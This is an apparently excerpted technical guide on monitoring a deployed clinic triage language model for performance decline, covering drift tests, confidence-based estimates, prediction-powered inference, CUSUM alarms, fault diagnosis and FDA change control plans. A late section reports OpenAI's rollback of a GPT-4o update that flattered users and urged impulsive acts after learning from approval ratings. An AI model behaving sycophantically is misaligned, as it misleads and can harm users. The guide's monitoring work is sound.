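Suppose patients have no more emergencies than before, but the clinic's new phone app encourages them to describe minor complaints in dramatic language. Urgent messages still make up 10% of the total, and the model still catches 80% of them. If f is the share of routine messages that it now flags,

0.8 × 0.10 + 0.90f = 0.24

f = 17.8%

The model's accuracy is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.822 × 90% = 82%. Here are both explanations, for 10,000 messages a week:

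| | Urgent messages | Correct flags | False flags | Missed emergencies | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 1,000 | 800 | 900 | 200 | 89% |
| More patients are seriously ill | 2,000 | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 88% |
| The model raises more false flags | 1,000 | 800 | 1,600 | 200 | 82% |

The staff would want to respond to these situations in opposite ways. If more patients are seriously ill, the clinic needs more nurses and perhaps a model that flags patients more readily. If the extra flags are false, the nurses are wasting time on them and the model should flag patients less readily.

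Other combinations could produce the same flagged share, because it depends on the share of urgent messages, the catch rate and the false-flag rate, and all three can change. For example, urgent messages could still make up 10% while the model catches only 60% of them and flags 20% of routine messages. The flagged share would again be 24%, but accuracy would be 78% and the clinic would miss 400 emergencies.

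A broken data feed is another possible cause. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music service that predicts which customers will cancel. Its data show a fall in listening. If customers really are listening less, more of them will probably cancel. But if the software failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, the true risk hasn't changed.

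Leest and colleagues show how costly a wrong guess about the cause can be. They estimated the model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. These are the average errors in the estimates:

| Assumption behind the estimate | Customers really listen less | Records are missing |
|---|---|---|
| The customers have changed | 0.01 | 0.16 |
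| The data feed has changed | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| The score has not changed | 0.12 | 0.09 |

An estimate based on the wrong cause was worse than assuming that the score had not changed. The clinic already counts failed record lookups every day, so the staff should check that count before drawing conclusions about patients.

### Why unlabelled data cannot settle the question

Collecting more unlabelled messages would not help the clinic choose between these explanations. Such messages give information only about Q(x), the distribution of inputs in use. The full distribution is

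Q(x, y) = Q(x) Q(y | x)

and the same Q(x) is compatible with any Q(y | x), the chance that a given message is urgent. Two situations that differ only in Q(y | x) produce the same messages, the same embeddings and the same flags, so no test on these data can tell them apart. Lipton and colleagues call the task impossible without assumptions about how the data change.

The staff can partly check the assumption of label shift. If the share of urgent messages has doubled and nothing else has changed, the new messages should look like the old ones with each urgent message counted twice and each routine one counted 0.89 times. Lipton and colleagues suggest making this comparison with MMD. A clear mismatch would rule out a pure label shift, but a change in how patients write could also produce a match.

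Labeling a few messages would help much more. A nurse could read 50 of the flagged messages, chosen at random. About 33 should be urgent if more patients are seriously ill, and about 17 if the model is raising more false flags.

Concept shift is even harder to notice, because the inputs may not change. Suppose a guideline like the earlier one on infants with a fever reclassifies 300 of the clinic's 10,000 weekly messages from routine to urgent, but the model still marks them all as routine. Missed emergencies rise from 200 to 500 a week and accuracy falls from 89% to 86%, but patients write the same messages and the model still flags 17% of them. The stability index stays near zero, and every other test on unlabelled data raises an alarm only as often as expected by chance.

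Dolin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their test for covariate shift assumes that the right answer for each input has not changed, and they say this is usually impossible to verify without a separate test. Their test for concept shift needs labels from both before and after release.

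## Find out whether performance has fallen

This week's rise in flags at the invented clinic has at least two possible explanations. If more patients are seriously ill, the model is wrong on 12% of messages, about the same rate as at release. If the model is raising more false flags, it is wrong on 18%. The staff can try to estimate the error rate without labels, have a nurse check some messages, and then keep tracking the error rate as more labels come in.

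### The model's own confidence

Suppose the provider returns a probability with each verdict. The simplest estimate uses the average confidence:

1. For each new message, take the probability that the model gave to its own verdict.
2. Average these probabilities over all new messages.
3. Treat the average as the model's accuracy.

This works if the model is well calibrated on the new messages. If the model is overconfident, the estimate is too high.

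Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replaced the average with a threshold, which corrects for overconfidence on the old data:

1. On the old labelled messages, find the confidence threshold at which the share of messages below it equals the error rate.
2. Find the share of new messages below the same threshold.
3. Treat that share as the new error rate.

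For the invented clinic, the threshold is 70%:

| Confidence on the 1,000 test messages | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 840 | 50 | 890 |
| Less than 70% | 50 | 60 | 110 |

The method misjudges 100 of these messages, 50 in each direction, so the total is exact. This week, 1,200 of 10,000 messages are below the threshold, so the estimated error rate is 12%. This suggests that more patients are seriously ill.

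The estimate is right only if the two kinds of misjudgement still cancel out on the new messages. Suppose the clinic's phone app leads patients to call a mild headache "unbearable", and the model wrongly flags these messages with 95% confidence. These mistakes are above the threshold, so the method doesn't count them, and the true error rate could be 18%. Both methods would also fail if a new guideline made some of the model's answers wrong, because the model's confidence in them would stay the same.

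### Disagreement between models that fit the old data

Many different models can fit the same old data about equally well. If they also agree on the new cases, the old data probably settle the answers there. If they disagree, the model in use may well be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues base their method, D3M, on this idea:

1. In training, the developers give the network a last layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each case. The model's normal answer comes from averaging over this range.
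2. Before release, the software takes a random batch of old cases, without labels, and draws many alternative sets of answers from the plausible scores. It records the largest share of cases on which any set differs from the normal answers. It repeats this for many batches to learn the usual range.
3. In use, it does the same with a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement is higher than in, say, 90% of the old batches.

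Nobody needs the training data after the second step, which is useful if they contain patients' records. An older method, Detectron, keeps the training data and trains further models during monitoring. The table shows how often each method detected changes that really did make a model worse, with a false-alarm rate of 10%:

| Data | Method | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
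| Heart disease, different hospitals | D3M | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| | Detectron | 24% | 57% | 82% |
| Photographs, collected anew | D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| | Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| Tissue images, different hospitals | D3M | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| | Detectron | 97% | 100% | 96% |

D3M did well on the tissue images, but its results on heart disease were erratic. With 20 cases, its detection rate averaged 25% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this noise and say that D3M needs careful tuning.

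The researchers also tested D3M on hospital records, using a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on data from before 2018 did almost as well in later years, and D3M raised few false alarms. Another model, trained on adults aged 18 to 52, got clearly worse as the researchers mixed in patients of other ages, and both D3M and the rival methods detected the decline.

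The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, and even then, more disagreement does not always mean lower accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues prove that accuracy falls if disagreement rises by at least 2(d + e), where d is an upper limit on the total variation distance between old and new inputs, and e is the error rate allowed on the old data. But their proof also uses the fact that disagreement cannot rise by more than d, so this condition can never hold for a model that makes any errors. The support for the claim that D3M picks out harmful changes therefore comes from the experiments.

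D3M can't detect a decline caused by a new guideline, because all the plausible models learned the old one. Nguyen and colleagues describe another failure, which can occur if the original model is poorly trained. The plausible models may then be able to disagree with it as much on old cases as on new ones, in which case D3M has little power to detect a real decline, however many new cases it receives.

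The clinic rents its model and can't change the last layer, but it can send the messages to the rival model too. The two models gave different verdicts on 6% of the test messages. If they now differ on 26%, at least one of them must be wrong each time, so at least one has an error rate of 13% or more. This conclusion needs no assumption about the patients. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the models are right, because both could be following an outdated guideline.

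### A few human labels and many machine-made ones

None of these methods can settle which explanation is right, so a nurse labels 200 of this week's messages, chosen at random. A second language model also labels all 10,000. The staff now have three estimates of how often the clinic's model is wrong:

| Source of the labels | Messages | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Second language model | All 10,000 | 13% |
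| Second language model | The nurse's 200 | 14% |
| Nurse | The same 200 | 19% |

The machine labels are plentiful but biased. On the 200 messages where the staff can check them, they put the error rate 5 points too low. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds this correction to the estimate from all the messages:

13% + (19% − 14%) = 18%

This favours the explanation that the model is raising more false flags. The correction works even if the second model is a poor labeller, because its bias affects both the 13% and the 14% and so cancels out on average. But the 200 messages must be a random sample of the same traffic. If the nurse checked only flagged messages, the correction would be wrong for the unflagged ones.

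How much the machine labels help depends on how often they agree with the nurse about the model's mistakes:

| | Nurse: model wrong | Nurse: model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine label: model wrong | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Machine label: model right | 14 | 158 | 172 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

The nurse's labels alone give an estimate of 19% with a standard error of 2.8 points. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.1 points, about what 340 labels from the nurse would give without any machine labels. Its 95% interval, 13.8% to 22.2%, excludes the 12% that the staff would expect if more patients were seriously ill and nothing else had changed.

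It just includes 22%, the error rate in the earlier example where the model catches only 60% of urgent messages and also raises more false flags. Suppose 34 of the 38 mistakes the nurse found are false flags and the other 4 are urgent messages the model missed, out of 20. The Wilson interval for the share of urgent messages missed then runs from 8% to 42%. The staff know that false flags have increased, but this interval is too wide for them to tell whether the model also misses more urgent messages.

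Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a version with a weight η on the machine labels:

η × (machine estimate, all messages) + (nurse's estimate) − η × (machine estimate, checked messages)

With η = 1, this is the calculation above, and with η = 0 it ignores the machine labels. The more closely the machine labels track the nurse's, the higher the best weight. For the clinic it is about 0.8, which gives an estimate of 18.2% with a standard error of 2.0 points. Using the clinic's own model as the labeller would be pointless, because its labels would always match its verdicts and the machine estimate of the error rate would be zero.

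### Looking every week

The clinic has to keep checking, but ordinary weekly tests at the 5% level would very probably raise a false alarm within a year. The staff could make each test stricter so that the chances of a false alarm add up to 5% over all future weeks. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) considers giving week i a share of the 5% proportional to 1/i². By week 52, the test could use a level of only about 0.001%, so only very strong evidence would raise an alarm. This is stricter than necessary if each week's test also includes the earlier data, because the results then overlap heavily.

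An anytime-valid bound instead holds at all times at once, so the staff can look as often as they like. One way to construct it is to imagine a bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 11%. The staff start with a stake of 1. After each labelled message, they multiply it by 1.89 if the model was wrong and by 0.89 if it was right. If the error rate really is 11%, the average factor is

0.11 × 1.89 + 0.89 × 0.89 = 1

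so the stake doesn't grow on average. By a result called Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%, however long the bet continues. If the error rate is 18%, the stake reaches 40 after about 200 messages on average.

The staff can make such a bet against every possible error rate. The lower bound is the smallest rate against which the stake has not yet reached 40. It rises as evidence accumulates, and the chance that it ever exceeds the true error rate is at most 2.5%.

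Podkopaev and Ramdas compared this kind of bound with an ordinary one on simulated data. Both had the promised false-alarm rate of 10% when the researchers checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked repeatedly as data arrived, the ordinary bound's false-alarm rate soon exceeded 10%, but the betting bound's did not.

### An alarm when the lower bound passes a limit

Podkopaev and Ramdas use these bounds in a rule for raising alarms:

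1. At release, calculate an upper bound on the risk from the labelled test data.
2. Add the tolerance that the users have set.
3. As labels arrive, update an anytime-valid lower bound on the running risk, which is the average risk since release.
4. Raise an alarm as soon as the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The loss must be bounded, as it is with right-or-wrong scoring, and the cases must be independent. The clinic can largely meet the second condition by labelling a random sample of each week's messages, even if the same patient writes several times. The rule needs no assumption about the kind of shift, so it also works if the right answers change. It still works if labels arrive late. The betting bound above requires a constant error rate, so the researchers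 use a different bound when performance drifts.

For the clinic, the upper bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any loss between 0 and 1. With 1,000 test messages, an error rate of 11% and a tolerance of 5 points, the limit is

0.11 + √(ln 40 / (2 × 1,000)) + 0.05 = 0.11 + 0.043 + 0.05 = 20.3%

Suppose the error rate rises to 18% and stays there. This is 7 points above the release rate, more than the staff wanted to tolerate. But the running risk never exceeds 18%, so the lower bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever passing 20.3%. More labels after release won't help, because the test before release was too small.

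With 10,000 test messages, the limit falls to 17.4%, and the rule will eventually detect an error rate of 18%. However, even if the higher rate began on the first day, any anytime-valid test at this level would need at least about 26,000 labels on average to tell 18% from 17.4%. At 85 labels a week, collecting that many would take about six years.

The staff can lower the limit by using a tighter bound or a smaller tolerance. Hoeffding's inequality is loose when mistakes are rare, and Podkopaev and Ramdas found that bounds that adapt to the variance were much tighter and led to earlier alarms. For the clinic's 1,000 messages, an exact bound for right-or-wrong scores gives an upper bound of 13.1% and a limit of 18.1%, which is still just too high to detect 18%. If the staff also reduce the tolerance to 2 points, the limit falls to 15.1%, and the rule can detect 18% with far fewer labels. It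 seems best to calculate the limit before release, because a rule with a tolerance of 5 points can in practice miss a rise of 9.

This rule has the advantage of ignoring harmless changes. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on handwritten digits, then gave it altered images and set the tolerance at 10 points. Blurring the digits or drawing zigzags over them did not consistently cause alarms. Moving the digits consistently caused alarms, although people would probably find that change the easiest to cope with. In another experiment, which added fog to photographs, only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

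They also tested a rival method, the conformal test martingale, in which a stake grows when new cases look unusual compared with earlier ones. The stake behaved similarly in two simulated drifts, one harmless and one harmful. The method also failed to detect a harmful shift that was present from the first day, because nothing changed after that.

### Adding machine labels to the alarm rule

Zhang and colleagues combine this rule with prediction-powered inference. At each step, their monitor receives a few labelled cases and a larger number of unlabelled ones, and a second model labels both. The monitor calculates the corrected error estimate for that step, averages the estimates since release, and compares an anytime-valid lower bound with the limit. It sets the weight η using only earlier steps, which preserves the guarantee against false alarms.

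They tested it with one human label and 15 unlabelled cases per step:

| Task | Source of machine labels | Alarm with human labels only | Alarm with machine labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images as noise increases | A larger image model | Step 800 | Step 760 |
| The same images, scored by squared error | The monitored model's own confidence | Step 790 | Step 760 |
| Answering questions, with harder ones from step 200 | Another language model | Step 530 | Step 500 |

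In a third task, decoding radio signals as conditions changed, the combined method also raised alarms earlier on average.

The true risk passed the limit at step 600 in the first row and step 280 in the last. The machine labels therefore shortened the delay from about 200 steps to 160, and from 250 to 220, a modest gain equivalent to 30 or 40 human labels. A better labeller helps more. With GPT-4.1 as the labeller, the alarm for the question-answering task came at step 450. An earlier method that uses no labels after release raised no alarm during the first image test.

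The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. At the clinic's limit of 5%, both methods would take longer. Machine labels can also cause delay, because the corrected estimate for a single step can be below 0 or above 1. The bound has to allow for this wider range, so the method is faster only if the machine labels reduce the variance enough to compensate. With a poor labeller, a fixed weight of 1 could do worse than using human labels alone, while the adjustable weight did about as well as human labels alone.

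### Sudden falls and the running average

A long good record can hide a sudden fall. Suppose the invented clinic's model has an error rate of 11% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 25%. If the staff label the same number of messages each week, the running risk k weeks later is

(50 × 11% + k × 25%) / (50 + k)

The running risk passes the 17.4% limit only after 43 weeks, and the lower bound takes longer. The running risk takes 99 weeks to pass the 20.3% limit. If the error rate had been 25% from the first day, the running risk would have been above both limits immediately.

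Zhang and colleagues defend the running average because they want to detect lasting declines rather than brief ones. That may suit an owner who would respond to an alarm by retraining the model at great expense. But the clinic can send messages back to the nurses for a few days, so it would rather know early.

One remedy, which Podkopaev and Ramdas describe, is to start a new test every week and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. The newest tests exclude the long record of good performance that would otherwise delay an alarm. However, this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. If each test has a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 weeks, but the staff should expect one over enough years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a related method for detecting harmful changes, which has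 a shorter expected delay when the rise in loss is larger.

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, deal with the same problem. Dolin and colleagues cite work that used one of them, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), to track changes in the inputs of medical AI. The clinic can apply it to mistakes. To detect a rise in the error rate from 11% to 18%, it keeps a running score S:

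S = max(0, previous S + s)

where s is ln(0.18 / 0.11) = 0.49 for a wrong answer and ln(0.82 / 0.89) = −0.08 for a right one. At an error rate of 11%, the score tends to fall. It can't go below zero, so a long good record doesn't build up credit that later mistakes must use up. At 18%, it tends to rise.

If the staff raise an alarm when S reaches 9.1, the average time to a false alarm is at least 8,840 labels, or two years at 85 labels a week. A rise to 18% takes about 420 labels to detect, or five weeks, whether it occurs in the first month or the fifth year. A rise to 25% takes about two weeks to detect.

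CUSUM is so much faster here partly because it makes the easier comparison of 18% with 11%, while the alarm rule tests whether the error rate is above 11% plus a tolerance and a margin for the small release test. CUSUM also treats the 11% as exact. If the true rate at release was 13%, which the release test can't rule out, the CUSUM score falls less than half as fast in normal weeks and false alarms become much more common. The clinic could sensibly use CUSUM for early warning, and a running-risk rule with a smaller tolerance for firmer evidence of a lasting decline.

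If the staff run separate charts for infants, older patients and each kind of mistake, the false alarms add up across the charts. Dolin and colleagues point to methods that limit the expected share of false alarms among all alarms, even with continuous monitoring.

Missed emergencies need their own chart, because a rise in the overall error rate may come entirely from false flags. Only about 8 or 9 of the 85 messages labelled each week are urgent, so with the same two-year limit on false alarms, CUSUM would take about 28 weeks to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%. In that time, the model would miss about 2,800 more emergencies than at the old rate. To detect the fall sooner, the clinic needs to label more urgent messages, for instance by using the watch-list sample.

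## Respond to an alarm

At the invented clinic, the nurse's labels show that the model is wrong on about 18% of this week's messages, up from 11% at release. Most of the extra mistakes are false flags. These lengthen the nurses' queue, but the staff can tolerate them for a day or two while they find the cause. If the alarm had been about missed emergencies, nurses should have taken over the messages before anyone looked for a cause.

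### Look for the cause in order

| Possible cause | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Faulty logging or data feed | The stored prompts differ from what patients wrote, or the log and the mail system contain different numbers of messages |
| Changed model or service | The fixed prompts get different answers than at release |
| Changed inputs | The rise comes mainly from one group or source of messages, and the labelling rule is the same as before |
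| Changed meaning of the right answer | A nurse who relabels old test messages by today's rules, without seeing the old labels, gives many of them a different label |

The first two checks need no new labels, and relabelling comes last because it takes the most work. Nurses are never perfectly consistent, so the staff should compare the number of changed labels with the usual disagreement between two nurses. The staff should complete every check even if they find a cause early, since two things may have changed in the same month.

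At the clinic, the message counts match, record lookups fail no more often than usual, and the fixed prompts get the same answers as before. Then a nurse reads 30 flagged prompts and notices that many begin with "Reason: new symptoms". Two weeks ago, the company that runs the clinic's website launched a contact form with a required menu that offers "new symptoms" and "worsening symptoms" but nothing for repeat prescriptions or paperwork. Patients who want those choose "new symptoms", and the form puts their choice at the top of the message.

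| | Old route | Web form | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages this week | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 1,020 (17%) | 1,380 (34.5%) | 2,400 (24%) |
| False flags (estimated) | 540 | 1,060 | 1,600 |

In the nurse's labelled sample, 23 of the 34 false flags were on messages sent through the form. The fixed prompts could not reveal this fault because they never pass through the form. The monitoring plan requires an immediate review of any new source of messages, but nobody had told the medical director about the form.

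### Estimate how much a repair would recover

The menu may not be to blame, since the patients who use the form may differ from those who don't. Counterfactual model testing, the method that Leest and colleagues propose, can help to check this. It reproduces a fault in old data whose right answers are known:

1. Take old labelled cases and introduce every fault found in the current data. For example, if customers' ages are now missing in 60% of cases, delete the age in 60% of the old cases and fill the gaps the way the live system does.
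2. Weight the old cases so that they resemble the current population, using only inputs that the faults have not affected.
3. Run the model on these cases and calculate its score.
4. Undo one fault, leave the others in place, and calculate the score again.

The difference between the two scores is the repair gain:

gain = V(G, M with one fault repaired) − V(G, M)

V is the model's score, G the current population and M the current state of the data feed.

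Leest and colleagues tested the method on twelve public datasets and three prediction tasks with dated records, using three families of model and six kinds of simulated fault. The table shows the average error of the estimated gain in accuracy, in percentage points, for the model that predicts which customers will leave a music service:

| Simulated fault | Assume no gain | Reproduce the fault only | Reproduce the fault and the change in customers |
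|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values | 2.35 | 1.55 | 0.87 |
| Out-of-date values | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Changed conversions, such as currency units | 1.09 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

Predicting that every repair will bring no gain produces an average error equal to the average size of the real gain. The full method was therefore off by about a third of the average gain from a repair, which is accurate enough to rank repairs whose gains differ widely.

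A simulated twelve-week run with five faults shows why ranking faults is useful. In week 6, a failed link to customer profiles affected many records, but repairing it would have helped little. In week 9, correcting the currency units offered by far the largest gain, but the estimated gain was slightly negative without the weighting for changes in customers. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered the F1 score. The method failed to predict a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving had almost doubled.

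Leest and colleagues simulated all the faults and have not tried the method in a live system. In the main experiments, they also assumed that engineers had identified the faults correctly. The method needs detailed records of how the system produced each input. It would miss a change in how the unaffected inputs relate to the right answers, such as one caused by a new guideline, because weighting cannot reproduce that change.

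The clinic's version is simple because the fault is a single line of text. A nurse chooses the menu option that each of the 1,000 test patients would probably have picked, and the staff run the model with that line added. It still catches 80 of the 100 urgent messages, but false flags rise from 90 to 265 and accuracy falls to 71.5%. With 40% of messages coming through the form, the expected accuracy is

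0.6 × 89% + 0.4 × 71.5% = 82%

This matches the error rate of about 18% from the nurse's labels. Removing the line should therefore recover about 7 points of accuracy and spare the nurses 700 false flags a week.

### Compare the possible responses

| Response | What it repairs | What it can break | Tests to run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Inputs that reach the model in a different form than in the test | Anything that relies on the feed as it is now | Replay stored messages, then label a sample of new ones |
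| Roll back | A fault that came with a new model version, prompt or setting | Improvements that came with the same update | Fixed prompts |
| Send affected messages to nurses | Immediate harm, whatever its cause | Waiting times for other patients | None for the model, but check the waiting times |
| Change the decision threshold | A poor balance between false flags and missed emergencies | One error rate rises as the other falls | Both error rates on recent labelled messages |
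| Recalibrate | Probabilities that are consistently too high or too low | Probabilities for groups where they were right | Calibration for each group, then both error rates |
| Retrain or replace the model | Outdated rules, or inputs that the model cannot handle | Cases that the old model got right | The whole test procedure, then a silent run |

Raising the threshold takes a minute, but it can cause the clinic to miss more emergencies. Suppose the provider returns a probability with each verdict, and the staff raise the threshold until the model flags 1,700 messages a week again. The chart of flagged messages would look normal, but the higher threshold would also remove some correct flags. If the catch rate fell from 80% to 68%, the clinic would miss 320 emergencies a week instead of 200.

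Recalibration changes the probabilities but usually keeps the messages in the same order. It suits a pure label shift. If the share of urgent messages rises from 10% to 20%, the odds that a message is urgent increase by a factor of 2.25, from 1:9 to 1:4. A message that had a 30% chance of being urgent (odds of 0.43) now has a 49% chance (odds of 0.96). If the staff had wrongly concluded that more patients were seriously ill and made this correction, the model would have flagged even more prescription requests.

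Retraining on the form's messages could also do harm. The model would learn that "new symptoms" usually means a prescription request. Once the website company corrected the menu, the model would underrate patients who chose that option and really had new symptoms. Retraining makes more sense after a guideline changes, if a nurse first relabels the old messages by the new rule.

### Give a retrained model its own baseline

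The old baseline no longer describes a model after it is retrained. Suppose the clinic did retrain, and the new model got 92% of messages right and flagged 14%. If the staff kept the old baseline, the lower flag rate would raise an alarm in the first week, while a later fall in accuracy from 92% to 89% would look normal. The staff should test both models side by side, as they would for a new version from the provider, and store the new model's results as its baseline. The fixed minimum in the monitoring plan should not change.

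The clinic could train a new model on its own log, but the old model chose which messages the nurses read. In a normal week, they read the 1,700 messages it flags and mark 800 as urgent. If the clinic labels the other 8,300 as routine, it mislabels the 200 urgent messages that the old model missed, and a new model trained on the log would learn to miss such messages too.

Testing on the log would hide this problem. The old model would appear to catch all 800 urgent messages. A better model that caught those 800 and 100 that the old model missed would appear to raise 100 extra false flags. Labels based on later outcomes can also mislead, because treatment changes the outcomes. The staff should instead use the nurse's weekly random sample. At 85 messages a week, it provides about 4,400 labels a year, around 440 of them urgent. The staff should keep the most recent labels for testing.

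### The clinic's decision

The medical director asks the website company to stop adding the menu choice to messages and does not change the model, the prompt or the threshold. Until the change is live, the nurses keep reviewing every flag.

The staff first replay this week's 4,000 form messages without the extra line. The model now flags 700 of them instead of 1,380. The new rate, 17.5%, is close to the rate for the old route. This supports the diagnosis but doesn't show that the verdicts are right. People may write differently in a form than in an email, and the clinic's certificate doesn't cover new sources of messages. After the repair, a nurse therefore labels about 385 randomly chosen form messages, enough to give a good chance of ruling out a fall in accuracy to 84%. If the labels don't rule out such a fall, nurses will read all the form's messages until the staff know more.

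The old baseline still applies because the model and prompt have not changed. The staff restart the CUSUM chart at zero and mark the two faulty weeks in the log, so that nobody later uses them as a baseline or as training data. The nurse's sample was too small to show whether the model also misses more emergencies, so the staff label extra messages from the watch list.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

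When a new model version introduces a fault, rolling back to the previous version is often the quickest repair. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used, because it made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

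Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, were generally positive, and users seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of the hands-on testing, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI weighed the testers' vague unease against the good results and decided to release the model.

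The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy. Among other changes, the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating to measure success. A model that learns to please users will do well on such a test even if it pleases them by flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

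| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began to release the update |
| Friday 25 | Completed the release |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded from early use and user feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable; changed the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

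*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users had complained that the model was obsequious. The reversal was fast, but 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many of them. Changing the prompt reduced the harm while engineers prepared the slower rollback. Other organisations could do the same if they keep the previous version ready to run.

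OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its account doesn't include measurements of how sycophantic the model was before or after the update.

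### Approve later changes in advance

A maker of medical devices cannot always release a corrected model as soon as it is ready, because a significant change normally needs a new submission to the US regulator, the FDA. A predetermined change control plan allows the maker to get approval for specific later changes, and for the tests they must pass, when the FDA first authorises the device. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a webinar, describes three parts:

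- The description of modifications lists each planned change.
- The modification protocol sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and the update procedure for each change.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

In the FDA's example, a maker has an approved plan to speed up software that highlights possible cancers, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The maker can release a retrained version that is 20% faster and equally accurate without a new submission. It needs a new submission for a version used with a different dose of the imaging drug, because the plan doesn't cover that, and probably also for a planned change that fails its tests.

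Predetermined change control plans are optional. The FDA issued its final guidance on them, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in December 2024, and the current version dates from August 2025. The plans do not permit autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

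Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease from CT scans, shows how such a plan works in practice. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared Fibresolve's second version with its first on the same 300 patients. The new version also uses age, sex and lung capacity, and the system uses the old version when these are missing. The new version detected 37 of 83 cases, compared with 34 for the old one, and correctly ruled out the disease in 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188. The two versions disagreed on ten patients, and the new one was right about eight of them. An exact McNemar test on these ten patients gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance.

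The plan required only that sensitivity and specificity fall by no more than 10 points and still meet the original minimums of 30% and 80%. Ten points is a generous margin for a test that finds 41% of cases. The researchers, who include staff of the manufacturer, acknowledge that reusing the original patients is not an independent validation. Repeated reuse would also make it easier to end up with a version that happens to suit those 300 people. The FDA does ask makers to compare each modified version with the unmodified device, which guards against small losses adding up.

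Few makers use these plans. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) found that only 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices authorised by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had one (reported by Eglovitch, 2026, in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices, and suspect there are barriers that nobody has yet identified. Only 83% of the plans had a publicly reported modification protocol, so for the rest, outsiders can't tell how the maker will test a change.

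A plan also covers only changes that the maker foresaw and controls, which is a problem for devices built on another company's language model. In an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, the FDA asked how makers should detect and respond to that company's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. Comments are due by 19 October. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is not even draft guidance and that formal policy may be months or years away. For now, a maker in this position would be wise to have its supplier promise to give notice of every new version and to keep the old one available long enough for the maker to test both.
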